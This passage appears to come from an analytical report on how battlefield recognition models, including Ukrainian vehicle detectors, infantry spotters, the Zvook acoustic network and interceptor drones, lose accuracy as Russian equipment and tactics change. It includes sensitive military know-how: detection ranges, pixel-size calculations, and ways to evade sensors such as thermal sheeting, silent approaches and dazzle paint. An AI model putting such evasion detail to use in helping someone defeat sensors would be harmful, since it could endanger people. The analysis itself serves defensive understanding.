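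For the early designs, a model trained on tan vehicles might have missed white ones if it relied on colour. The flat plates over the bonnet and windscreen were still visible, though, and training on pictures of a few white examples would probably have helped. The black paint hid those plates only at a distance. Once the armour was inside the vehicle, retraining on ordinary camera pictures would have helped very little. Islamic State went from the first of these stages to the last in about five months.

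Its designs also spread in a more orderly way than turtle tank designs. Kaaman says that the group's bureaucracy could change designs across its whole territory at once, and that the workshops in Raqqa appear to have continued where those in Mosul left off. Pictures from one city could therefore have helped a developer prepare a model for the next.

A vehicle's behaviour sometimes showed that it was a threat when its appearance didn't. During the battle of Mosul, a small drone almost always followed a car bomb to its target while the drone's operator directed the driver by radio. A quadcopter keeping pace with a white pickup, or a pickup speeding towards an army position, was better evidence than the pickup's paint. A detector that examines one frame at a time can't use a vehicle's speed or route.

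The disguise also depended on having civilian traffic to blend into. After losing Raqqa in 2017, Islamic State fought mostly in thinly populated desert and went back mainly to tan and plain armoured vehicles, so old training pictures of tan vehicles would have become useful again. Around Hajin, where the vehicles were under constant aerial surveillance and had few civilian cars to hide among, the group's workshops eventually gave up on concealment and put more explosives on the outside.

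## Changes in how forces move

An army can make a recognition model less useful by moving differently, even if it keeps the same equipment and isn't trying to fool software. In spring 2022 Russian columns stopped driving along the roads of northern Ukraine because Russia was retreating. In 2025 Russian infantry began crossing the front in groups of two or three, mainly to survive drones.

### From road cameras to drone video

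The Avengers team began as a group of volunteers in 2022. CSIS reports that the metadata of roadside videos showed where each sighting took place, so the team could follow Russian columns while they were in the north. The team's roadside models lost much of their use when Russian forces left the area.

The footage lost its usefulness because few Russian vehicles drove past the cameras, although the cameras still worked. A model trained on that footage would probably still have recognised a Russian truck on the same road, but it was poorly suited to the drone video the team had to search instead.

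A roadside camera films the sides and fronts of vehicles from nearby, while a drone mostly films their roofs from far away. At a distance of 30 metres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers about 35 metres of road. A seven-metre truck takes up about 390 pixels of a 1,920-pixel-wide frame, compared with 38 pixels in the earlier example of a drone one kilometre away. A model that relies on cabs and wheels to recognise trucks would not detect either at 38 pixels.

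The vehicles' behaviour had also changed. On a highway they follow one another in the same direction, against a background that hardly varies from day to day, but near the front they leave the road, park at odd angles and hide under trees. CSIS gives no accuracy figures for the roadside models on either kind of footage, so outsiders cannot tell how much each difference affected accuracy.

Fixed cameras still have some use. In *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that Avengers finds 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week in footage from drones and fixed cameras.

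After 2022 the team focused on building a store of labelled footage for training new models. The labels record details such as season and resolution, so developers can select footage for a particular purpose. The team and its partners then trained many small models, each for one source of footage, such as a particular drone or satellite images. According to CSIS, these were much more accurate than a single general model. They should also be easier to replace individually when a drone gets a new camera, although someone has to keep checking all of them.

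Private companies can also use the data. A drone manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera and usual flight height. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's exclusive war data trains AI*, the company's developers submit their code to a secure platform that runs the training, so the company never handles the footage.

The team tested the models with the validation set described earlier, which it had set aside and which included recoloured, hidden and netted tanks. The variations CSIS mentions all affect how a tank looks, not where vehicles drive or how many travel together, which is what changed in 2022.

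*UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Britain signed an agreement for access to the data on 24 August 2026. The footage shows how Russian forces move under constant drone surveillance in Ukraine. An army fighting somewhere with fewer drones might face enemy columns again, and would need to check that its models could still find them.

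### Infantry in twos and threes

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with more than a hundred mechanised battalion tactical groups. Clark's *The Russian Military* (2025) reports that Russia abandoned these groups after heavy early losses and, during 2023 and 2024, developed assault tactics that rely on speed and dispersed movement. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's new frontline tactics* (2025) describes a further change in 2025, from attacks by 10 to 20 soldiers to attempts by one, two or three to slip through unnoticed.

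*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes how such a group moves, based partly on footage from June and August 2025. The soldiers carry several days of supplies and use handles to hold thermal sheeting or small tents away from their bodies. Each has a radio around the neck and a torch between the legs to light the ground. A command post watches them by drone and directs them to a hiding place near Ukrainian positions. Once enough have gathered and the weather is bad, others follow quickly on motorcycles, in buggies and sometimes in armoured vehicles.

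Infiltrators also use forests, tunnels and fog. Some entered the city of Kupiansk by crawling through gas pipes under a river, according to Forces News' *Masquerade warfare and barefoot infantry*. In Euromaidan Press' *Russian frontline assaults now rare as 60-70% of infiltrators die*, a Ukrainian officer estimates that 60-70% die on the way. This suggests that Ukrainian forces eventually find most infiltrators, but it doesn't show whether software or people find them.

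The groups have not shrunk steadily. Watling gives a size of two to five, while Small Wars Journal's *The Dispersion Paradox* (2026) gives four to six for the same year. In November 2026 a Ukrainian brigade commander told NV that groups of five to seven walked up to 15 kilometres through the woods (*Ukrainian brigade commander describes fighting in forests near Lyman*). When short of men, the Russians sent two or three, or even one. Another brigade reported groups of two to four at the end of that month (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*).

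Armoured attacks still occur. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) describes Ukrainian vehicles appearing 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in March 2026, in a type of attack that had been rare since 2023. If Russian developers had removed armoured columns from their training data in 2025, they would have had to add them back within months.

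### What different models would notice

Most detectors process one frame at a time. Other models compare frames to detect movement, or look at how people and vehicles are grouped. The same change in tactics can affect these models very differently. The effects below are inferred from how the models work, not from test results.

| Change | Model that reads single frames | Model of motion or grouping |
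|---|---|---|
| Two soldiers instead of 15 | Each soldier looks the same as before | The formation is gone |
| Thermal sheeting | A warm body becomes a faint or cool patch | The patch still moves |
| Walking under trees | Branches hide parts of the body | Movement shows only in the gaps |
| Short dashes between hiding places | A soldier in the open looks the same as before | Each movement is brief, and a soldier lying still gives no signal |
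| Fog | Outlines fade | Outlines fade, but several frames together may reveal more than one |

A single-frame detector is more likely to miss a small group of soldiers than a large one, even though each soldier looks the same and the model has not gone out of date. If the detector has a 30 per cent chance of finding any given soldier, it will flag at least one of 15 soldiers 99.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁵), but at least one of two only 51 per cent of the time. These figures assume that each soldier's chance of being found is independent. Soldiers under the same trees are often hidden together, so the real difference is smaller.

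Systems that depend on the number of soldiers in view are more vulnerable when forces move in small groups. The Saker scout drone can identify "troop formations", according to Forces News' *Ukraine trains army of robot drones to identify Russian troops*. If its developers trained that class on larger groups, it may miss a pair of soldiers. Vezha, which ranks video streams by activity, could have a similar weakness. Two people crossing a field produce very little activity, so their stream could rank near the bottom, where an operator is less likely to watch it.

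Thermal sheeting can hide a person from a heat camera because the camera measures radiation from the surfaces facing it. A sheet that touches the body warms up and starts to show, but one held away from the body stays closer to air temperature, and a shiny one also reflects the cold sky. A model trained on warm human shapes may then miss the person. If the sheet is colder than the ground, though, it appears as a dark patch that a retrained model could learn to detect.

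Movement could also reveal the soldier, but it is hard to measure from a distance. In the earlier example, each pixel covers 18 centimetres. A soldier walking at one metre per second moves between five and six pixels a second, or about a fifth of a pixel between frames at 30 frames a second. So the software has to compare images several seconds apart and correct for the drone's movement, which shifts the whole picture.

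CSIS describes two kinds of neural network that use information from successive video frames. A three-dimensional convolutional network applies its filters to a stack of frames, so it can respond to a shape that shifts between them. A recurrent network processes the frames in order and retains information from earlier ones. Both require more computation than checking occasional still images, which is a disadvantage on a cheap drone with a small processor.

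Detecting movement is easier with a stationary camera. UNITED24 Media's *No hiding for Russian troops as Ukrainian ground drones gain AI vision* describes a ground robot with one mode that alerts its operator to any change in the image and another that looks specifically for people. The first mode doesn't depend on what soldiers look like, so thermal sheeting or a new uniform shouldn't make it go out of date, but it will also react to dogs and swaying branches.

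### Fewer targets, hidden targets and outdated models

If a unit's software flags half as many soldiers this month as last, the model may be out of date. But fewer soldiers may have passed under the cameras, or the soldiers may have been harder to see. Leaving false alarms aside,

flags = soldiers under the cameras × share visible in the video × share of visible soldiers that the model flags.

In this invented example, each of the three causes produces the same fall from 120 flags to 60.

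| Situation | Soldiers under the cameras | Visible | Flagged if visible | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 200 | 80% | 75% | 120 |
| Half as many under the cameras | 100 | 80% | 75% | 60 |
| Better concealment | 200 | 40% | 75% | 60 |
| Outdated model | 200 | 80% | 37.5% | 60 |

Retraining would help only in the last case. More flights might help in the second row if drones had been grounded, but not if the enemy had left, as it did in northern Ukraine. Better concealment calls for closer passes or different sensors.

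Fog can reduce all three factors at once. *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways* (Axe, 2026) reports that fog lay over part of the Donetsk region for nine hours on 13 November 2026 and halved the number of Ukrainian drone sorties. The drop in sorties alone would have meant that fewer soldiers passed under a camera. Those who did would have been harder to see, and a model trained mostly on clear pictures might have missed some who were still visible. This last effect is distribution shift but not signature drift, because it came from the weather rather than from a change in the enemy.

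Clear weather can increase detections even if the model has not improved. Axe (2026), in *Russian troops love fog*, reported at the end of November that there had been far less fog than usual that season, so the software could have flagged more soldiers than in the previous autumn.

To find out why detections have fallen, a unit could log its flight hours and ask experienced people to label a sample of recent video. If the labelers find soldiers the model missed, the model is at fault. If they find none, the soldiers may have been hidden or absent, and the unit needs evidence from outside the video, such as prisoners' accounts or reports of fighting behind the line. Rerunning the model on the old validation set would only reproduce the earlier score.

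Thermal sheeting shows why labellers need to know the enemy's current methods. If someone who has learned to look for cold patches can find them in the video, a model could probably learn to find them too. But more training on the same kind of video won't help if the sheet matches the ground behind it.

A model that misses visible targets may have been weak from the start rather than out of date. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes an officer in Ukraine's drone forces who says that AI-assisted drones regularly failed in battlefield tests to detect targets that pilots could see, and who blames poor training. A programmer quoted in the same article says that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels across. To show that a model has gone out of date, someone would have to test it on comparable footage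 from before and after a change in enemy equipment or tactics.

The Ukrainian ministry's detection rate of 70 per cent doesn't show how often infantry are detected. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists infantry in the Avengers data and applies the figure to all enemy targets, but it gives no separate rate for soldiers on foot and doesn't explain how the ministry counted targets. If annotators counted only the targets they could see in the video, the figure leaves out every soldier they didn't see.

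### Recognising soldiers by uniform and movement

After finding a person, the software or its operator must work out whose soldier it is. Forces News, citing a report by the journalist David Kirichenko, says that Ukraine's AI drones are reportedly learning to recognise Russian troops' uniforms and behaviour from videos. The Defense Post's *Ukraine Develops Drones That Can Recognize, Shoot ‘Based on Uniforms’* describes a Ukrainian start-up's drones that can also recognise uniforms, but require a person to confirm a coordinated attack.

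Neither account gives an accuracy figure or describes a test with soldiers from both armies. The Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale by early June 2025. The aim is still plausible. In Kirichenko (2024), *The Rush for AI-Enabled Drones on Ukrainian Battlefields*, the head of the innovation hub at the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones says that footage of troop behaviour is among the training data developers need most.

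Uniforms help a model identify soldiers only at short range. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS explains in ThePrint that models learn to recognise targets from their shapes and colours. In the drone example, a soldier's shoulders are about three pixels wide at one kilometre, too few to show a camouflage pattern. At 100 metres they are about 27 pixels wide, and a ten-centimetre armband is five pixels wide. Many attack drones carry analogue cameras, which produce much poorer pictures. Thermal cameras show neither colour nor printed pattern, so at night the uniform may provide no information.

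Soldiers can easily change the clothing and markings that identify their side, so these cues are unreliable even at close range. They can swap an armband in seconds, cover a jacket with a white snow suit or put on captured clothing. If both armies wear similar camouflage patterns, a recognition model has to rely on smaller details such as helmets and pouches, which soldiers also replace and capture. Infiltrators hiding under thermal sheeting may show no uniform.

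Soldiers in civilian clothes are a more serious problem. Euromaidan Press' *Recon teams are Moscow’s weapon of choice* (2025) reports that some Russian infiltrators dressed as civilians, and UNITED24 Media's *Drones force Russia into barefoot infantry and masquerade warfare* shows a Russian soldier in a tracksuit. Attacking while posing as a civilian is perfidy, a war crime. The disguise causes the same concept shift as the vans. A model that identifies soldiers by their uniforms will miss these soldiers. If developers train it to treat people in ordinary clothes as targets, it will flag residents who have stayed in the city.

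In 2024, Kirichenko quoted a Ukrainian drone pilot who asked what Ukraine would do if Russian soldiers began dressing as civilians to avoid being targeted. Later reports that they did so don't show that recognition software was the reason, and civilian clothes also deceive human drone pilots and sentries.

Movement is no more reliable as a sign of nationality. Gait analysis software has to follow a person's legs and arms over many frames, which requires far more than three pixels. A heavy pack, deep mud or an injury also changes how anyone walks. Tactics don't distinguish the armies either. Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) says that small Ukrainian assault groups also advanced mainly by infiltration during an offensive that autumn. A model trained mostly on videos of Russians could learn to classify two people creeping along a tree line as Russian,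 and then flag a Ukrainian pair doing the same.

Location would normally help prevent that mistake, but infiltration has made it less dependable. The institute describes Russian and Ukrainian positions as intermixed, with neither side holding a continuous line. A soldier five kilometres behind the nearest Ukrainian strongpoint may be Russian, and one walking west may be a Ukrainian returning from a patrol. As positions mix, up-to-date reports of friendly soldiers' locations become more important.

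A model could correctly identify a soldier's uniform as Russian and still direct a drone at someone it is unlawful to attack. The laws of war protect soldiers who clearly surrender, and those whose wounds leave them unable to fight, as long as they commit no hostile act.

A single frame may show raised hands if the camera is close, but it shows much less about whether a soldier lying on the ground is wounded, dead or waiting to move on. Several minutes of video would help tell these apart, but an attack drone often has only seconds. Surrenders are rare compared with attacks, so developers have fewer examples to train models on. Neither Forces News nor The Defense Post mentions a class for surrendering or wounded soldiers.

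An attempted surrender may well be visible only through a drone's camera. One Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until surrendering. If a soldier raises both hands after an operator has locked a drone on to them, a tracker that only follows that patch of the image will not release the lock in response. The operator has to see the gesture and break off the attack, and can do neither if jamming has cut the link to the drone.

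## Attack drones that change their sound, shape and flight

Armies also use recognition models to find incoming weapons. Russia's Shahed drones, which it now builds itself under the name Geran, fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on impact. Ukraine searches for them with microphones, radars and cameras. Since 2022, Russia has changed the drones' sound, heat, shape and speed.

### How Zvook turns sound into a picture

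Radar has trouble detecting low-flying drones and missiles because the curve of the Earth hides them at a distance. In 2022 Ukrainian engineers began using Zvook (Ukrainian for "sound"), a network of listening stations, to detect those that radar misses. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Acoustic Detector for FPV Drones*, each station has a curved mirror half a metre across that focuses sound on to a microphone, and a computer processes the recording.

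The software turns the recording into a spectrogram, an image of how a sound's frequencies change over time. It cuts the recording into slices a fraction of a second long, measures the energy at each frequency, and draws each slice as a column of light and dark pixels. It places the columns side by side, with time running from left to right and pitch from bottom to top. A neural network can search this image for the pattern of an engine's sound much as it would search a photograph for a tank.

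If a drone's two-bladed propeller turns 100 times a second, a blade passes any given point 200 times a second, so the spectrogram shows a bright line at 200 hertz and fainter ones at 400 and 600. Movement shifts these lines because sound waves bunch up in front of the drone and stretch out behind it. At 185 kilometres per hour, the 200-hertz line would appear at about 235 hertz as the drone flies straight towards the station and at about 174 hertz once it has passed. A jet engine has no propeller and produces a broad band of noise, so its spectrogram looks different.

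CSIS reports that the network first filters out cars, birds and people, then sorts the remaining sounds into types such as helicopters, cruise missiles, petrol-engined drones and turboprop aircraft. It detects drones up to 4.8 kilometres away and cruise missiles up to 6.9 kilometres away. A detection usually appears in the Delta battlefield system within 12 seconds. The newest stations also measure the direction of a sound, so several together can work out a drone's position, course and speed.

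CSIS gives a false positive rate of 1.6 per cent but doesn't say what it is a percentage of. Dmytro Believtsov, one of the developers, says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Hear and destroy* (2023) that 99.9 per cent of the recorded sound is background. If the software wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of background clips, 100,000 clips would produce about 1,600 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. No air defence unit could work with so many false alarms, so the figure more likely means that 1.6 per cent of alarms are false. CSIS doesn't describe any test that produced the figure, and AlgorithmWatch's *From cloning actors’ voices to detecting missiles* (2022) noted that operational details were scarce.

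The first versions detected missiles with only about 50 per cent accuracy, partly because of distribution shift. The developers had trained the network on phone videos of missiles passing close by, but the stations had to recognise distant ones. The software also mistook mooing cows for missiles, which took a month to fix because the team could find few recordings of cows to train on.

### What Russia has changed

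Most of the dates below come from CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a study of how the drone developed. The sensors in the third column are mostly inferred from the kind of change.

| First reported | Change | Sensor that would detect it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese copies of the piston engine | Microphone, if the sound differs | Securing supplies |
| 2023 | Foam layer inside the airframe | Radar | Unclear, possibly concealment |
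| November 2023 | Black paint | Colour camera | Concealment at night |
| November 2023 | Modem, probably for finding routes around air defences | Radar and linked microphones, through the new routes | Avoiding defences |
| January 2024 | Jet engine in the old airframe | Microphone, thermal camera and radar | Speed |
| 2024 | Video camera on top | Camera at close range | Reconnaissance |
| 2025 | Air-to-air missile, followed within four months by decoy missiles | Camera at close range | Fighting off helicopters and interceptors; the decoys were for deception |
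| Summer 2025 | Radio network that lets operators steer drones in flight | Radar and linked microphones, through changes of course | Control |
| March 2026 | Two small attack drones carried on top | Camera at close range | Attacking more targets |
| 2026 | New airframes, higher speed and altitude | All of them | Performance |
| November 2026 | Engine off before impact, very low approach | Microphone and radar | Concealment |

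Black paint affects how a drone looks on a colour camera at night but makes little difference on a thermal one. One of Russia's two factories at first painted only the undersides, while the other painted the whole drone, so a developer would have needed pictures of both paint schemes.

The jet engine changed more of the drone's signature than any earlier modification. Russia used an Iranian jet version by January 2024 and began using its own, the Geran-3, on a large scale in late July 2025, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine faces 8x more jet-powered Russian drones than last year* (2026). Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman, said at the time that its flight made it look like a cruise missile on radar. Zvook could also mistake it for a cruise missile, since its developers trained it to recognise the jet engines of cruise missiles. The defenders would still get an alert, but they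 might fire an expensive missile at a drone that a cheaper weapon could have stopped.

A camera model would have had less trouble than a sound model with the Geran-3, which kept the triangular outline of the propeller version. The shape changed only in 2026, with the Geran-4, a smoother, stronger version of the triangle, and the Geran-5, which looks more like a cruise missile. Sound models therefore had to handle a new signature about two years before camera models did. Zoria (2026), in *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine*, reports that a monitoring channel has since described a reworked, faster Geran-5. Ukrainian officials had not confirmed the channel's description.

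Russia made most of these changes for performance, though often in response to Ukrainian defences. *DIU published data on the Russian jet drone "Geran-4"* (Online.UA) reports that, according to Ukraine's military intelligence, Russia developed the Geran-4 to counter interceptor drones. It can reach 500 kilometres per hour and an altitude of 5,000 metres. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) also links its speed and altitude to evading cheap interceptors. The decoy missiles come closest to an attempt to mislead a person or model identifying the drone, but they were probably meant for Ukrainian helicopter crews rather than recognition models.

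Propeller drones were still more numerous than jets overall in August 2026, although jets made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some strikes, according to *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026). The mix can also change within weeks. Ihnat told the Kyiv Independent that Russia launched five times as many jets in July as in June (*As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*, 2026). This change in proportions is label shift, which affects even a model already trained to recognise both types.

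Higher speed also shortens the warning that a correct detection gives, and retraining can't recover the lost time. Sound from 4.8 kilometres away takes 14 seconds to reach a station, and the alert may take another 12. By then, a propeller drone flying at 185 kilometres per hour has covered 1.3 kilometres, and it reaches the station about 67 seconds after the alert. A jet flying at 500 kilometres per hour, if detected at the 6.9-kilometre range given for cruise missiles, would arrive only about 18 seconds after its alert.

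### Why a new sound takes about a week to learn

When a new drone or missile appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, CSIS reports. The team then updates the software on every station remotely. CSIS doesn't say how long the training and installation take, so the whole process probably takes somewhat longer than a week.

Collecting the first set of recordings took four months in 2022, because the software had to recognise overflights before it could save them automatically, and it needed saved recordings to learn to recognise them. A network that already detects engine sounds can save the sound of an unfamiliar engine even if it gives it the wrong label, which a person can correct afterwards.

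The stations also stay in one place, with the same microphone, mirror and surroundings every night, so a new engine may be the only unfamiliar sound in a recording. The developers can compare the recording's time and place with radar tracks or wreckage to find out what made the sound.

Russia's frequent attacks provide the recordings. It launched nearly 7,500 drones in May 2026, or about 240 a day, and a drone that passes ten stations can produce ten recordings. These are less useful than recordings of ten different drones, but each has its own distance and background noise. Collecting enough recordings of a rare prototype would take longer than a week. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian air defence downs new jet-powered UAV armed with missile* (2026) reported the loss of a Geran-4 in January, but its regular combat use began only in May, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine’s defence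 intelligence details Russia’s new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone*. One or two early flights are too few for a training set, but they alert developers to the new drone.

Zvook only has to separate a few classes. A new engine means adding one class or widening an existing one. Black paint, cameras and decoy missiles don't affect the model unless they change the sound.

Recognising targets from a strike drone's camera is harder, because the camera films each target from a new height and angle, against different ground, and the model may have to separate infantry, civilian cars, lorries, artillery and tanks. Strike drones fly often enough to produce plenty of video, but a particular turtle tank may appear in only a few clips. The drone destroys itself in the attack, so developers get its footage only if the radio link worked. The model is also harder to update, which matters when comparing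 retraining times. Zvook's stations are permanently connected to a network, while someone probably has to load new software on to attack drones that are already with their units.

Some changes make drones hard to detect by microphone, however quickly the team retrains the model. In 24 Канал's *Політ у тиші* (2026), the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov says that Russian jet drones switch off their engines just before impact and coast to the target. He denied a rumour that they carry an extra electric motor for silent flight. Vivdych's *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (2026) reports the Institute for the Study of War's judgement that the tactic may let drones get past some acoustic sensors. At 500 kilometres per hour, a drone would travel 1.4 kilometres in ten seconds of silence. Sensors further back along the route could still pick up the engine, but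 those around the target would have little to detect.

Drones can also avoid the microphones by flying high. At 5,000 metres, a drone is beyond Zvook's 4.8-kilometre range for drones even when it is directly overhead, although a jet may be audible from further away. Euromaidan Press' *Zvook covers Ukraine's skies for under €50 million* says the sensors cover altitudes of 1,000 metres and below. Detecting Russian drones that fly above the microphones' range or arrive silently therefore requires other sensors.

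An enemy could also play false engine sounds. NATO JALLC's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026) lists protection against deception among the things acoustic sensor networks still need. Believtsov thought noise decoys impractical because the stations are on Ukrainian territory, where Russian troops can't set up loudspeakers. That argument is weaker if a drone carries the loudspeaker.

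### Interceptor drones and the Brave1 Dataroom

Ukraine shoots down many Gerans with interceptors, small fast drones that ram their targets or explode beside them. Crews steer many interceptors through a camera, but some can now find and follow the target themselves. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says its newest interceptors destroy Shaheds autonomously.

The training data for such models comes partly from the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform that Ukraine built with the American company Palantir. *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using Russian War Data* (2026) describes its contents as visual and thermal recordings of several types of aerial target, made with different sensors, in different weather and at different times of day. This variety should prevent a model from depending on conditions such as a clear blue sky. But the collection may not contain the latest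 Geran, and Ukraine's defense ministry hasn't said how soon it adds new variants.

Small changes to a Geran may have little effect on what an interceptor's camera shows until the last moment. Suppose the interceptor has a thermal camera with a 40-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide. At 500 metres, a Geran-2 with its 2.5-metre wingspan is four or five pixels wide, too few to show whether the wings form a triangle. At 100 metres it is 22 pixels wide, and a missile 12 centimetres thick on its back would be about one pixel thick.

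The jet engine's heat is visible from further away. NV's *Massive thermal footprint leaves Russian turbojet drones exposed to IR interceptors* (2026) quotes a drone veteran's view that this heat makes jet drones prime targets for infrared interceptors. A Ukrainian colonel makes a similar point about the Geran-3 in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new drone outruns old Shahed by four times*. A change made for speed may therefore help a thermal model once developers have trained it on the new signature, just as the turtle tank's bulk may help a retrained camera model.

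That advantage depends on the direction of approach. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres per hour can chase a propeller Geran from behind, closing the last 500 metres in almost 16 seconds. It can't catch a jet flying at 500 kilometres per hour from behind and has to meet it head-on, which leaves little more than two seconds. At 30 frames per second, the model gets about 68 frames instead of 470. The camera also films the jet's nose, while the hottest exhaust is at the back. If most of the training video came from chases, the jet's speed would cause a distribution shift even if its shape stayed the same.

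According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Interceptor Drone Downs Jet-Powered Shahed for the First Time*, the jet-powered Geran-3 cruises at 300 to 350 kilometres per hour because flying at full speed uses up its fuel too quickly. It accelerates on the last stretch or near known air defences.

Nobody has published a recognition model's accuracy on the Geran-3, Geran-4 or Geran-5, for either sound or images. The Defence Ministry says one company can automate 95 per cent of the interception process, but that figure measures the share of the work that is automated, not how often the system recognises a drone. The Kyiv Independent reports a peak interception rate of around 95 per cent when most of the drones had propellers. That rate measures the whole defence, including radars, guns, jamming and pilots, so it could fall against jets because interceptors are too slow, even if every model recognised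 every drone.

The first confirmed interception of a Geran-4 is also poor evidence of how well recognition models handle new variants. Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Use Geran-4 Jet-Powered Strike Drone for First Time* (2026) reports that an air defence unit hit the drone on 3 May 2026 with a STING interceptor controlled from a remote command post, but it doesn't mention a recognition model. A proper test would need a validation set of the new variants, with misses and false alarms reported separately for each one.

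### What a miss and a false alarm cost

A missed drone can kill people on the ground. The Kyiv Independent reports that on 20 August 2026 a large overnight bombardment killed 15 people in Kyiv, and drones killed two more during the day. Nothing suggests that a recognition error caused these deaths.

A false alarm usually costs much less than a missed drone. A typical interceptor costs about $2,300, and the Alexa Spatium, a jet interceptor that entered Ukrainian service in August 2026, can return for reuse if it doesn't attack anything. Suppose each Geran that gets through causes $230,000 of damage and an interceptor stops half of those it is sent after. Launching one prevents $115,000 of damage on average if the target is real, so launching at every flag breaks even if 2 flags in 100 are correct. Counting the deaths prevented would lower that break-even share further.

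The calculation leaves out some harms of false alarms. An interceptor chasing a flock of birds isn't available for the next drone, which matters when hundreds arrive in one night. According to CSIS, many Ukrainian radars stay off to avoid attack and switch on in response to acoustic alerts, so a false alarm from Zvook, such as one set off by a mooing cow, could lead a radar crew to reveal its position. Ukrainska Pravda's interviewees also raised the risk that crews who get too many false alarms will stop trusting the system, though they said the military had accepted frequent errors at first, when it had no alternative.

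An interceptor's mistakes are much more serious when the aircraft it might hit has people on board. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, which removed most of the aircraft an interceptor might hit by mistake. But Ukrainian helicopters still hunt Geran drones, and Russia has armed some drones to attack those helicopters. An autonomous interceptor could therefore find a friendly helicopter close to its target. Training the recognition model to identify helicopters as a separate class would help, as would giving the interceptor their positions before launch.

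*A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (Kaszeta, 2026) describes how Lithuania is deploying Sky Fortress, a Ukrainian acoustic network that reportedly grew out of Zvook. Attack drones are rare in Lithuania and civilian aircraft fly every day, so a much higher share of the alarms would be false than in Ukraine. Light aircraft with piston engines could be especially hard to tell from propeller-driven Gerans by sound.

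Ukrainian drones have reportedly strayed into Lithuanian airspace too, after Russian jamming sent them off course. A model that labelled one as Russian would be wrong, but the Lithuanians might still need to shoot it down, because a stray armed drone is dangerous whoever launched it. For a light aircraft, the defenders need to check its radio transponder or look at it through a camera before they attack.

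## Paint and tyres meant to mislead the model

Most of the changes described so far had an ordinary purpose, such as stopping drones, flying faster or replacing lost vehicles. In two cases, though, Russian forces seem to have changed their equipment's appearance to mislead software. In 2023 they began laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and in May 2026 photographs appeared of army trucks with black and white stripes.

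### Tyres on parked bombers

A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Tu-160 bombers there had them too, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). By 6 September, an Su-34 strike aircraft near Voronezh apparently also had tyres on it. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* compares it with other Su-34s in the same paint, which look lighter from above.

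Around that time, Ukraine began firing a version of its Neptune missile at targets on land. The Neptune reportedly has an infrared camera in its nose, as do the British and French cruise missiles that Ukraine had already received. Near the target, such a missile compares the camera's picture with stored images. The War Zone argued that the tyres were probably there to disrupt this comparison. Others thought the tyres gave some physical protection against drones, and both explanations could be right.

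Tyres hardly change a bomber's outline. A Tu-95 has a wingspan of about 50 metres, so from above it still looks like a large cross with swept wings. The tyres mainly change how the surface looks, adding dark spots to a grey wing on an ordinary camera. In infrared they probably show up for part of the day, because thick rubber warms and cools more slowly than thin metal. These changes should weaken the match more for software that compares brightness across the whole aircraft than for software that relies on the outline.

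The best-known evidence that tyres mislead models is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, in September 2024. Moore said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), the remark does not name Russia, cite a test or explain why anyone had put tyres there. The War Zone nonetheless reported it as confirmation of Russia's motive. Moore used the example to argue for letting soldiers label new images and retrain models themselves. If retraining takes six months, Moore said, the enemy can put something else on top the next day.

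Later accounts add little. *Why tires are placed on the wings of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers* (2025), from the Russian news site www1.ru, describes the tyres as a trick against target identification systems, but it cites Moore for this, so it is not independent Russian confirmation. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has never said whether the tyres work. Nobody has published a model's accuracy on the same aircraft with and without tyres.

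Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2 and the outline of a submarine at a naval base. Whereas tyres could make a missile miss a real bomber, these paintings were probably meant to cause false alarms. A painted bomber could draw a missile on to empty concrete.

### Stripes and swirls on trucks

The striped trucks appeared during Ukraine's campaign against Russian supply roads. In *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, Khomenko relays a report of 30 May 2026 about a KamAZ army truck with black and white stripes. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, published two days later, Newdick (2026) shows a Ural truck with a different pattern of leaf-like swirls. The paint extends over the wheels on both trucks.

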